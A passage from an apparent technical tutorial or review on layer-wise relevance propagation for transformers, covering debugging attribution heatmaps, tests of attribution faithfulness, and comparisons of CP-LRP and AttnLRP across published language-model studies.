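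The last thing to check is which score the backward pass starts from. In a batch of texts of different lengths, the last position may be padding rather than the last word. The predicted class may also be wrong. In one of LXT's examples, a BERT classifier labels a sentence containing the error "they has" as acceptable. The word "has" receives negative relevance because it counts against "acceptable", the class being explained.

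Most of GPT-2's logits are negative, which according to LXT can reverse the signs in a heatmap, especially for short prompts. The fix suggested in LXT is to start the backward pass with 1 for the chosen token and −1/N for every other token, where N is the vocabulary size. This explains how far the chosen logit is above roughly the average logit, so a constant added to all the logits almost cancels. LXT's description of this as equivalent to explaining the softmax output is inaccurate, because softmax gives likely alternatives much more weight than implausible ones, while this method weights them all equally. The difference between two words' logits is a more precise target for explaining why the model preferred one to the other.

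### Symptoms and likely causes

Correct code can still produce results that look like errors, such as a large score on the start token. In Arras and colleagues' example heatmaps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit assigned high relevance to the start token, while AttnLRP focused more on the subject of the sentence. A large start-token score may therefore come from the choice of method. It may also reflect a contribution that raises the logits of many words at once. Explaining the difference between two logits would remove that contribution.

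Exploding scores in a convolutional network may come from a rule's parameters. Binder and colleagues found that attributions became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low.

According to LXT, gradient shattering causes noisy heatmaps on image transformers, and the γ-rule is the recommended fix. Its example produces 15 heatmaps with different values of γ for the user to compare by eye. Choosing by eye favours heatmaps that look plausible over those that are faithful to the model.

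| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Scores explode | Division by values near zero, often after a softmax rule that gives relevance to zero logits; β too high or γ too low | Use modified gradients and the AttnLRP softmax rule, or hold the weights constant; lower β or raise γ |
| Sums double at each attention block | Both factors of a product receive the full relevance | Add the product rule and check for a fused kernel |
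| Sums vanish at normalisation | The gradient still passes through the divisor | Detach the divisor |
| Most relevance is on the start token | A contribution shared by many output words, or the known problem with Qwen 3 in LXT | Explain a logit difference and compare with CP-LRP |
| Grid pattern on an image | Noisy relevance that the first layer spreads over each image patch separately | Use the γ-rule in the linear and convolutional layers |
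| Sum equals the square of the score | The modified-gradient pass started from the score | Start from 1 |
| Signs look reversed | The chosen logit is negative | Explain a logit difference |

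## How to test whether an attribution is faithful

A correct implementation can still produce unfaithful attributions, because the LRP rules may misrepresent the model. Researchers test for this by removing input features, using data in which they know where the evidence is, randomizing the model's weights, or changing its internal activations.

### Perturbation curves

A perturbation curve tests the order in which an attribution ranks the features. We remove the features one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and record the output after each removal. We then start again with the full input and remove the least relevant features first. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The area between the two curves combines both results:

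area = (1/n) Σ_k (L_k − M_k)

Here n is the number of features, M_k is the output after we remove the k most relevant features, and L_k is the output after we remove the k least relevant ones. A larger area is better, and a random order scores zero on average.

For example, a three-token attention head with logits (2, 1, 0) and values (1, 0, −1) has an output of 0.575. The table shows its output after masking one token and after masking two. The outputs with no tokens masked and with all tokens masked are the same for every ranking, so they cancel when rankings are compared.

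| Ranking of the tokens | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (CP-LRP and attention rollout) | −0.269, −1 | 0.731, 1 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 2 (leave-one-out) | −0.269, 0 | 0.762, 1 | 0.68 |
| Average over all orders | 0.408, 0 | 0.408, 0 | 0 |

Attention rollout gets the same score as CP-LRP, although it gives positive relevance to the third token, which lowers the output. The curves test only the order of the features, not the size or sign of their scores.

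The leave-one-out ranking does worse because it is based only on single removals. Removing token 2 alone raises the output slightly more than removing token 3 alone, so token 2 comes last. But once token 1 is gone, only token 3 can lower the output to −1. You et al. observed the same effect on film reviews, where the difference between the curves was 3.14 for leave-one-out scores and 6.75 for CP-LRP.

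A steep early fall in the output can also mislead. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the output fell fastest at first for integrated gradients, then stopped falling, so looking only at the first few removals would favour that method. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that fool the model) and reports that LRP and occlusion did not produce them.

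### What should replace a removed feature?

A transformer can skip masked tokens, but a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five ways to fill removed patches:

- the average colour of the dataset
- content from a random training image
- a single colour drawn from the image itself
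- simple inpainting based on the surrounding pixels
- inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic images

The filled image may look unlike anything in the training data, so the output can fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence was removed. Fill taken from another photograph may support a different class, and constant patches can push a model towards classes such as "checkerboard".

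*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that when a test removes single pixels, the model's output falls partly because the pixels held information and partly because the removals leave isolated pixels. Such a test may therefore favour noisy attributions, which scatter their highest scores over the image. Removing whole patches reduces this problem.

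A replacement can also hide too little information. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment with its own mean colour hid less from a classifier than using one colour for every segment. The problem grew as the segments got smaller.

Blücher and colleagues compared replacements by filling randomly chosen patches and measuring how much probability the model still gave to its original class. Diffusion inpainting preserved the most probability. When average-coloured patches covered much of the image, the probability fell for a standard ResNet-50, but a ResNet-50 trained with a more elaborate procedure still recognised the object. We therefore can't judge a replacement just by looking at the images. A high probability doesn't always mean the replacement is suitable either, since putting every patch back unchanged would keep the probability high and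 make the test useless.

Blücher and colleagues built 40 versions of the perturbation test from four patch counts, five ways of replacing the removed patches and two models. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. They point out that someone who wanted a particular method to win could choose the version that suited it best.

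The proposed remedy is to use the area between the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first curves. Suppose the model's probability for the class averages 0.2 over a run of random removals. Removing the most relevant patches first can beat a random order by at most 0.2, whereas removing the least relevant first can beat it by up to 0.8. What replaces the removed patches changes this average, and therefore how well each curve can separate good methods from bad ones. The two maximum gains always add up to 1, so the area doesn't depend on the replacement in this way. Across the 40 versions, the area produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

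This is a good reason to use the area as the default measure, but it doesn't prove that the most common ranking is correct, because the model still has to classify unnatural images. The test also favours methods that compute their scores by replacing features in the same way the test does. Shapley values usually scored highest when their replacement matched the test's, although they did well even when it didn't.

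Another remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on images with the pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unlike its training data. But the retrained model is not the one we wanted to explain, and retraining takes a lot of computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) lists heavy computation and conflicting rankings as problems with perturbation tests.

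### Leave-one-out correlation

A leave-one-out test removes one feature at a time, records how much the output changes, and correlates these changes with the attribution. The test calculates this correlation for each example and then averages over the dataset. A 512-token text needs 512 extra forward passes.

Correlating attributions with leave-one-out scores assumes that removing one feature at a time reveals its importance. Attention self-repair and other forms of redundancy break this assumption and can severely distort the correlation. Suppose that f = min(1, a + b) + 0.3c and all three features equal 1, so the output is 1.3. Setting each feature to 0 in turn gives leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and 0.3. An attribution of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 shares the credit between a and b and accounts for the whole output, yet its correlation with the leave-one-out scores is −1.

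Interactions cause the opposite problem. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, each factor's score is the full 24, so the scores add up to three times the output. Removing pairs of features as well as single ones would reveal both problems. But a 512-token text has 130,816 pairs, so this is practical only for short inputs or selected features.

Removing an input also has different effects in convolutional networks and transformers. Suppose three inputs, each equal to 1, have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In a convolution, setting the first input to zero leaves the other weights unchanged, so the output falls from 1 to 0.5. In an attention head, masking the first token makes the softmax rescale the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, so the output stays at 1.

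We could replace the token with a placeholder instead, but the placeholder would still receive some of the attention weight. In the three-token head, masking the first token lowers the output by 0.844, while replacing it with a placeholder whose logit and value are both 0 lowers the output by 0.787. Leave-one-out results are therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the tokens were removed. You et al. warn that masking may also create inputs unlike the training data.

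The test naturally favours occlusion methods, which compute almost the same quantity. It disadvantages methods that share credit between redundant features.

### Tests with known evidence

Other tests compare the attribution with evidence that people marked in advance. For images, the test measures how much relevance falls inside an object's outline or bounding box. For question answering, it checks whether the most relevant token is part of the answer, or measures how closely the tokens with positive relevance overlap with the answer. For subject-verb agreement, we can attribute the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is" to the input tokens and check whether the subject receives the most relevance.

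These tests measure faithfulness only if the model uses the marked evidence. For the classifier that relied on a copyright tag, a heatmap that outlined the horse would pass the test despite being unfaithful, and a faithful heatmap would fail because it highlighted the tag.

Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their question-answering test, which they describe as a measure of plausibility. They include only questions that the model answered correctly, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model relied only on the marked words. They also point out that the model uses many tokens to find an answer, so a faithful attribution should highlight more than the answer itself. An overlap score penalises this extra relevance, even if it falls on a question word that helped direct the model's attention.

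We can check whether the model uses the marked evidence by changing that evidence. In "The keys to the cabinet are", replacing "keys" with "key" should remove the model's preference for "are". If it doesn't, the model is getting the grammatical number from somewhere else, and we should leave that sentence out of the test.

When test images contain only one object, a method can do well by highlighting the object, even if it ignores the class. Sixt and colleagues suggest this is one reason researchers didn't notice earlier that several LRP rules were insensitive to the class. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses a better design, with a digit and a shape in the same image. One model learns to name the digit and another the shape, so a faithful heatmap should highlight a different object for each model.

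Synthetic data doesn't guarantee that the model uses the intended evidence. If every 3 appeared beside a circle, a model trained to name the digit could rely on the circle instead. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with synthetic images whose object parts can be removed. The altered images still look coherent, and comparing the model's output with and without a part shows whether the model uses that part.

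### The dispute over randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of whether an attribution depends on what the model learned. The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The label test trains a copy of the model on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of the original model. If the heatmaps barely change, they can't explain what the model learned from its data.

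Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, failed the weight test because its heatmaps hardly changed. The heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model.

For Gradient×Input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs. Suppose the input is (3, 0, 1) and randomisation changes the gradient from (1, 2, −1) to (−1, 1, 1). The attribution changes from (3, 0, −1) to (−3, 0, 1), which reverses the signs but keeps the absolute values. In the experiments, the rank correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights, while the correlation between absolute values remained high. The same caution applies to the ε-rule on ReLU networks, where the two methods are nearly equivalent.

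The weight test provides part of the evidence against the z+-rule and the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Sixt and colleagues measured the change in the heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a z+ heatmap, so they also compared the inverted heatmap and kept the higher similarity. Similarity stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were randomised. It was also close to 1 when they explained a random class instead of changing the weights, whereas methods that passed scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

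*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found similar behaviour in SplitLRP, which applies the ε-rule to a network rewritten as the difference of two convex functions. When the weights of VGG-16's last three fully connected layers were randomized, the new heatmaps still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an attribution should depend on the model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when those weights are randomised. They found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did poorly in randomisation tests but clearly beat gradient methods in tests that replaced the most relevant image patches with blurred copies.

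Part of the explanation is that the similarity index favours noise. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is very low. A method that produced random noise would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise and gain the same advantage.

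Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the model unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make that pixel matter. Strong activations tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large. With random weights, the probability that the smaller activations outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones is at most about 3%.

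In ResNet-34, skip connections preserved even more of the original model. After one layer was given random weights, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects an attribution at all, not to decide which method is best.

This is a convincing argument against ranking methods by their similarity scores, but it doesn't refute the case against the z+-rule. Features shared between classes could explain why two heatmaps have the same blank areas, but not why the heatmaps are almost identical. The proof that the z+-rule loses information about later layers also doesn't depend on a similarity index. The good results of guided backpropagation point to a weakness in the occlusion test, because a method can score well by finding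 the main object even if its heatmap depends little on the class.

Cosine similarity can also mislead, because smooth, positive heatmaps can score highly even when their rankings differ. For example, the vectors (5, 6) and (6, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their order is reversed. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's heatmaps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their highest-scoring 10% of patches had an overlap of only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

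The choice of task also affects the result. Guided backpropagation passed the modified test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the routes relevance takes through the network instead of the final heatmaps. This comparison can distinguish a trained model from a randomised one even when their heatmaps look alike. It is useful for studying how a rule works, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the heatmap.

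### Interventions on internal components

We can check the relevance assigned to internal components, such as neurons and attention heads, against activation patching. We run a language model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", and store a component's activation from the second run. We then run the first prompt again, replacing the component's activation with the stored one. The resulting change in the difference between the scores of "are" and "is" measures the component's effect.

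We need to adjust relevance scores before comparing them with these effects. Suppose the output is 2a, and the activation a is 4 for the first sentence and 3 for the second. The relevance of a is 8, but patching in the second value lowers the output by only 2. To estimate the patching effect, we multiply the modified gradient by the change in the activation, as attribution patching does with the ordinary gradient.

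The second sentence determines what the test measures. Here it changes only whether the noun is singular or plural, so patching a component that recognises keys as objects may have no effect. Both sentences are natural, but the patched run can combine activations that never occur together in normal use. Patching one component may also have little effect if another supplies the same information, which patching groups of components can reveal.

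Comparison with patching results favours methods that use the same pair of inputs or a similar training objective, as the learned ranking of Arora and colleagues does. A fair test should patch components with low relevance as well as those with high relevance. Otherwise it can't detect important components that the attribution missed.

### A testing protocol

1. **Define the test in advance.** Choose the score to explain, the unit of removal and the replacement before looking at the results. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to such assumptions, so a study should report them.

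2. **Tune on separate data.** Achtibat and colleagues note that γ needs tuning for each model and dataset. Choose γ and any other settings on one set of examples, then test on another. Give every method a similar amount of tuning, because comparing a carefully tuned LRP rule with an untuned baseline would be unfair.

3. **Check for dependence on the model and class.** Randomise the weights and, separately, explain a different class. Compare signed scores and the overlap between the most relevant features. Use these checks to detect failures, not to rank the methods that pass.

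4. **Measure both perturbation curves.** Report the area between them as well as the separate curves, and repeat the test with at least two replacements. If the ranking changes, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that one method is more faithful.

5. **Add a test that matches the purpose.** Use leave-one-out scores for questions about single removals, and include some pairs to look for redundancy. Use marked evidence only after confirming that the model relies on it. For claims about internal components, use activation patching.

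6. **Include simple baselines.** A random order should have an area close to zero. In one text experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, it scored −0.07 ± 0.13. An edge detector is another useful baseline for images, because it shows how well a method can do without using the model.

7. **Calculate confidence intervals for differences.** Run all methods on the same examples and subtract their scores for each example. Suppose one method beats another by 0.1 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the second method could still be better. With 3,200 examples, it runs from about 0.07 to 0.13.

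If the tests disagree, their results should be reported separately, because an average could hide that a method ranks features well but is insensitive to which class it is supposed to explain.

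## Evidence from language models

Three studies compare CP-LRP and AttnLRP directly on language models and reach different conclusions. Achtibat et al. removed tokens from the input of LLaMA 2 and found that AttnLRP performed clearly better. Arras et al. tested how well each method finds the subject of a verb, and the better method depended on the model. A third study, by You et al., compared both methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT. CP-LRP agreed with those scores much better than AttnLRP did on short texts, but the two methods performed almost equally on longer ones.

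The studies use different models and tests. They also differ in which rules they change outside attention, and this difference matters a great deal.

### Removing tokens from the input

Achtibat and colleagues tested LLaMA 2-7B on two tasks. For IMDB film reviews, they trained a linear layer on top of the frozen model and reached 93% accuracy. For Wikipedia articles, the model predicted the next word from 512 tokens of context. They removed a token by setting its embedding vector to zero, and scored each method by the area between the two perturbation curves.

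| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The standard errors are at most 0.05 on IMDB and 0.15 on Wikipedia, so sampling noise can't explain AttnLRP's lead. CP-LRP also performed worse than gradient-weighted attention on Wikipedia.

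Only about half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP on LLaMA 2 comes from its attention rules. The rest comes from its rule for the model's gated feed-forward layers, where AttnLRP splits the relevance equally and this version of CP-LRP treats the gate as a constant. In an ablation, Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and replaced its rules in stages. The new attention rules raised the score from 1.72 to 2.09 on IMDB (47% of the total gain) and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia (53%).

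These shares may depend on the order of replacement, since the attention rules always came first. The attention stage also halves the relevance of the values while sending relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. Halving could affect the ranking by itself, because a route through the values of three attention layers keeps only an eighth of the weight it has under CP-LRP, while a route along the residual connections keeps all of it. The softmax rule's own contribution is unknown because the ablation has no stage that halves the relevance of the values and discards the other half.

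*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer look at how the rules interact. The method starts from the learned vector that produces the target word's logit and carries it backward through the layers. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position. The user chooses what share of the signal goes through the values, queries and keys in each attention head, and how much goes through the gate in each gated layer.

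By default, the method sends half of the signal through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, and it splits the signal equally in gated layers. It uses AttnLRP's softmax formula and holds the normalisation divisors constant, so these defaults amount to AttnLRP with the basic rule for linear layers. Sending everything through the values and nothing through the gate amounts to CP-LRP. The main comparison does not list AttnLRP or CP-LRP by name, but a sweep over the settings effectively compares them.

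Jantsch and colleagues ran this sweep with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 short IMDB reviews. Their score was the probability of the correct word when only the top-ranked tokens remained, minus its probability when only those tokens were removed. Higher scores are better. They removed tokens by setting embeddings to zero, as in the LLaMA 2 tests.

| | Constant attention weights | Equal split in attention |
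|---|---|---|
| Constant gates | 27.44 | 26.15 |
| Equal split at gates | 28.37 | 38.26 |

Changing only the attention rule lowered the score slightly, and changing only the gate rule raised it slightly. Changing both raised it by almost 11 points. Whether sending relevance through the softmax helped therefore depended on the gate rule, which applies to a different part of the network. In the LLaMA 2 ablation, by contrast, the attention rules helped even with constant gates.

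The sweep also indicates that the value path is the better choice if a user can follow only one. With an equal split at the gates, sending no relevance through the values lowered the score to 6.78, compared with 28.37 for sending all of it through them. The exact balance matters less, since a 60% share for the values scored 38.31, practically the same as an equal split.

Jantsch and colleagues report a single run. The default settings scored 30.17 on IMDB in their main comparison and 38.26 in the sweep, so the absolute scores appear sensitive to details of the set-up. The interaction between the two rules is large enough to take seriously, but it needs to be replicated on another model.

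### Finding marked evidence

The largest reported gap between the methods comes from question answering. Achtibat and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7b a passage and a question, and checked whether the token each method ranked most relevant was part of the answer. It was for 96% of the questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has neither gated layers nor expert routing, the figures were 94% and 91%.

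Much of the difference on Mixtral comes from outside attention. Replacing CP-LRP's attention rules raised its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70. Replacing the rules for the gated layers as well raised it to 0.78, and adding new rules for expert routing raised it to 0.96. Attention accounts for 43% of the gain, the gated layers for 17% and routing for 39%. Routing also uses a softmax to weight each expert's output, so part of routing's share may reflect the value of propagating relevance through a softmax, though it isn't evidence about attention.

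AtMan, a method that suppresses attention to tokens and measures the effect, had a lower accuracy (0.86) than AttnLRP on Mixtral, but its positive scores overlapped more with the marked answer (0.83 compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP). The test measures plausibility as much as faithfulness.

Subject-verb agreement gives a more specific target. Arras and colleagues built a dataset of 29,000 examples from natural text and used a grammatical parser to find each verb's subject. They scored only the examples that the model got right. One of their main measures is the mean reciprocal rank, in which an example scores 1 if the subject has the highest relevance, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/3 if third.

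| Model | Random | Gradient | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.149 | 0.718 | – | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| BERT-large | 0.149 | 0.551 | – | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| GPT2-small | 0.360 | 0.551 | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.360 | 0.546 | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.326 | 0.366 | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.326 | 0.311 | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 |

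AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, but the order reversed on both GPT-2 models, where ALTI-Logit came first. This ranking of CP-LRP and AttnLRP also holds on each of the six models when the methods are scored by the share of positive relevance that falls on the subject. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model size or one measure. Arras and colleagues say they don't yet understand it.

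The gated layers could explain why AttnLRP's lead is so large on Llama, because Arras and colleagues use different product rules for the two methods and Llama's feed-forward layers contain products. But BERT and GPT-2 have no gated layers, so gates can't explain why the results differ between those two families. Several other obvious features don't explain it either. GPT-2 shares LayerNorm, GELU and learned positional encodings with BERT. Like Llama, it uses causal attention and normalises before each block.

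A special token at the start of the text is another candidate. The standard tokenizers of BERT and Llama add one, but GPT-2's doesn't. In the Mount Everest example of Achtibat and colleagues, CP-LRP assigned high relevance to the start token, while AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to the correct token. If CP-LRP often ranks the start token first, the subject can rank second at best in those cases.

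The published scores are consistent with this explanation. On Llama-3.2-1B, CP-LRP placed the subject among the top two tokens in 69.0% of examples, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.533. The subject therefore came first in at most 38% of examples and second in at least 31%. On GPT2-small, the corresponding figures imply that it came second in at most 24%. Some other token thus outranked the subject much more often on Llama. The token can't be identified from these scores, but ranking the tokens again without the start token would be an easy test of the explanation.

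Arras and colleagues also tried a measure that rewards positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance on every other word. Both LRP variants did worse than random. They conclude that the measure rests on a false assumption about the sign of relevance. This seems right, since other words can also support the correct verb form.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You et al. used versions of BERT-base fine-tuned on two sets of film reviews, SST (short texts) and IMDB (longer ones). They correlated each attribution with leave-one-out scores based on masking, and measured perturbation curves by removing single tokens on SST and blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens on IMDB.

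| Method | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP had a much higher correlation with leave-one-out scores, but AttnLRP had a slightly larger area between the curves. AttnLRP was better at identifying the tokens that mattered most, since removing the most relevant tokens first lowered the output to an average of 0.05, compared with 0.22 under CP-LRP. CP-LRP was better at identifying tokens that hardly mattered. When the least relevant tokens were removed first, the output averaged 1.00 under CP-LRP and 0.88 under AttnLRP.

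On IMDB, the correlations were almost equal, but CP-LRP had the larger area. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features, which would make removing one feature at a time less informative. They describe CP-LRP as weaker than AttnLRP on removal tests, but it scored better than AttnLRP in their own IMDB results.

Rescaling could explain part of the difference in correlation on SST, because dividing an attribution by a negative sum reverses its signs. Apart from the effect of biases, CP-LRP keeps the sum close to the class score, but the softmax remainder in AttnLRP can change the sum's sign. If AttnLRP's correlation would also be 0.52 without rescaling, random reversals would have to affect about 29% of examples to reduce it to 0.22. If the perturbation curves used the rescaled scores, that many reversals would probably ruin them too, but AttnLRP's curves were good.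 Rescaling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though repeating the test with the original scores would show whether it does.

To locate the problem, You and colleagues applied the CP-LRP rule in some of BERT's 12 layers and AttnLRP's rules in the rest.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST, correlation | SST, area | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
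| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| 1–12 (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the gain in correlation came from the later half of the network. Holding the attention weights constant only in layers 7 to 12 did slightly better than holding them constant in every layer. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

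That conclusion is much weaker for IMDB, where the correlation was highest when the first seven to nine layers had constant weights and fell to 0.20 when only the last two did. However, using constant weights in only the last two layers increased the area from 6.36 to 6.67. The two measures therefore give conflicting results on whether constant weights help in the final layers.

The areas on SST are also unstable. Switching layer 1 from AttnLRP to CP-LRP, with constant weights already in the other 11 layers, reduced the area from 0.98 to 0.79. The difference of 0.04 between the two complete methods means little compared with changes of that size. The difference in correlation is far larger and changes more steadily with the number of layers, so it is the stronger finding on SST.

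### Why the studies disagree

| | Achtibat and colleagues | Arras and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA 2-7B, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5-XL | BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3.2 | BERT-base |
| Rules that also differ outside attention | Gated layers, and routing in Mixtral | Gated layers in Llama | None, as BERT has no gates |
| Removal method | Embedding set to zero | None | Attention mask |
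| Measure | Area between curves, answer accuracy | Rank and relevance share of the subject | Correlation with leave-one-out, area between curves |
| Better method | AttnLRP | AttnLRP on BERT and Llama, CP-LRP on GPT-2 | CP-LRP on correlation, mixed on area |

The gated layers explain part of the disagreement. AttnLRP's largest leads come from studies of gated models, where "CP-LRP" means holding both the gate and the attention weights constant. A fairer test of attention would use the equal split at the gates in both methods. AttnLRP still leads that comparison in the sweep by Jantsch and colleagues, by 38.26 to 28.37.

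But gates can't explain the results on BERT-base, where AttnLRP was better at finding the subject of a verb and CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out scores on SST. The task probably matters. To choose between "is" and "are", the model has to find the subject among other nouns, so the queries and keys are important. In a short film review, words such as "dull" supply evidence directly through their values. Most of the tasks in Ali and colleagues' earlier experiments were also of this second kind. GPT-2 doesn't fit this explanation, because CP-LRP was better at finding the subject there.

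The results also depend on the measure. A rank-based score is perfect whenever the subject ranks first, regardless of the other tokens' scores, while a correlation depends on the scores of all tokens, including many that barely affect the output. AttnLRP's steeper early fall and lower correlation on SST are consistent with this difference.

The removal methods also differ, but this difference doesn't obviously explain the results. LLaMA 2 has no biases in its attention projections, so a token with a zero embedding has a key and value of zero in the first layer. Its logit is then 0, so it still takes some attention weight from the other tokens. In BERT, a masked token's entire weight goes to the remaining tokens. Masking should therefore penalise a method that ignores changes in attention, yet CP-LRP had the higher correlation in the masking test. Running both removal methods on the same model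 would show how much the choice between them matters.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to study why open Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters preferred a wrong token to a correct one. The failures came from benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and the agent-task inputs averaged about 12,000 tokens.

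The cases Tan and colleagues studied may be unusually easy to explain. They kept a failure only if replacing a single token put the model back on a correct path and the wrong token's logit exceeded the correct token's by more than 1. Between 17% and 41% of the failures met both conditions, depending on the benchmark. Even among these, they found the attributions informative in some cases but not others. They chose AttnLRP because of the results of Achtibat and colleagues, so their choice is not independent evidence that it is better.

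### Tests on internal components

Attributions can also help researchers find the attention heads and neurons behind a behaviour. A common test is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Anna and Ben went to the park, Ben gave a ball to" with "Anna". Researchers pair each prompt with a version in which the two names swap roles and use activation patching to measure each component's effect.

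Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their method, RelP, on 100 such pairs and eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. RelP works like attribution patching but replaces the ordinary gradient with one modified by LRP rules. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better on the other models. The largest gains were for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, the running sum carried from block to block.

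RelP holds attention weights constant, so these results show that a method can estimate many internal effects well without propagating relevance through the softmax. The comparison is with ordinary gradients, so it doesn't show that constant weights are better than AttnLRP's rules. RelP also changes the rules for normalisation and activation functions, and either change could account for much of the improvement.

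In their sweep of the same task on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the attention heads and feed-forward neurons instead of tokens. They then kept or removed the top-ranked components and measured the probability of the correct name.

| | Constant attention weights | Equal split in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gates | 30.04 | 45.04 |
| Equal split at gates | 29.14 | 87.74 |

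AttnLRP's attention rules helped here with either gate rule, but far more with an equal split at the gates. Sending 90% of the signal through the gate and 10% through the other factor scored higher than the equal split, at 153.37. Scores can exceed 100 because a model that keeps only the helpful components may give the correct name a higher probability than the full model. For tokens in film reviews, the best gate setting was close to an equal split, so no single split suits both uses.

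RelP's rules correspond to constant attention weights with an equal split at the gates, the worst setting in this table. Several differences could explain why RelP still achieves high correlations. GPT-2 has no gates. RelP also uses a second prompt, so anything the two prompts share cancels, while Layer-wise Target Propagation scores each component from one prompt. Estimating the effect of swapping one activation is also a different task from choosing a set of components that can produce the answer together, so a rule that works well for patching may be a poor choice for finding a complete set.

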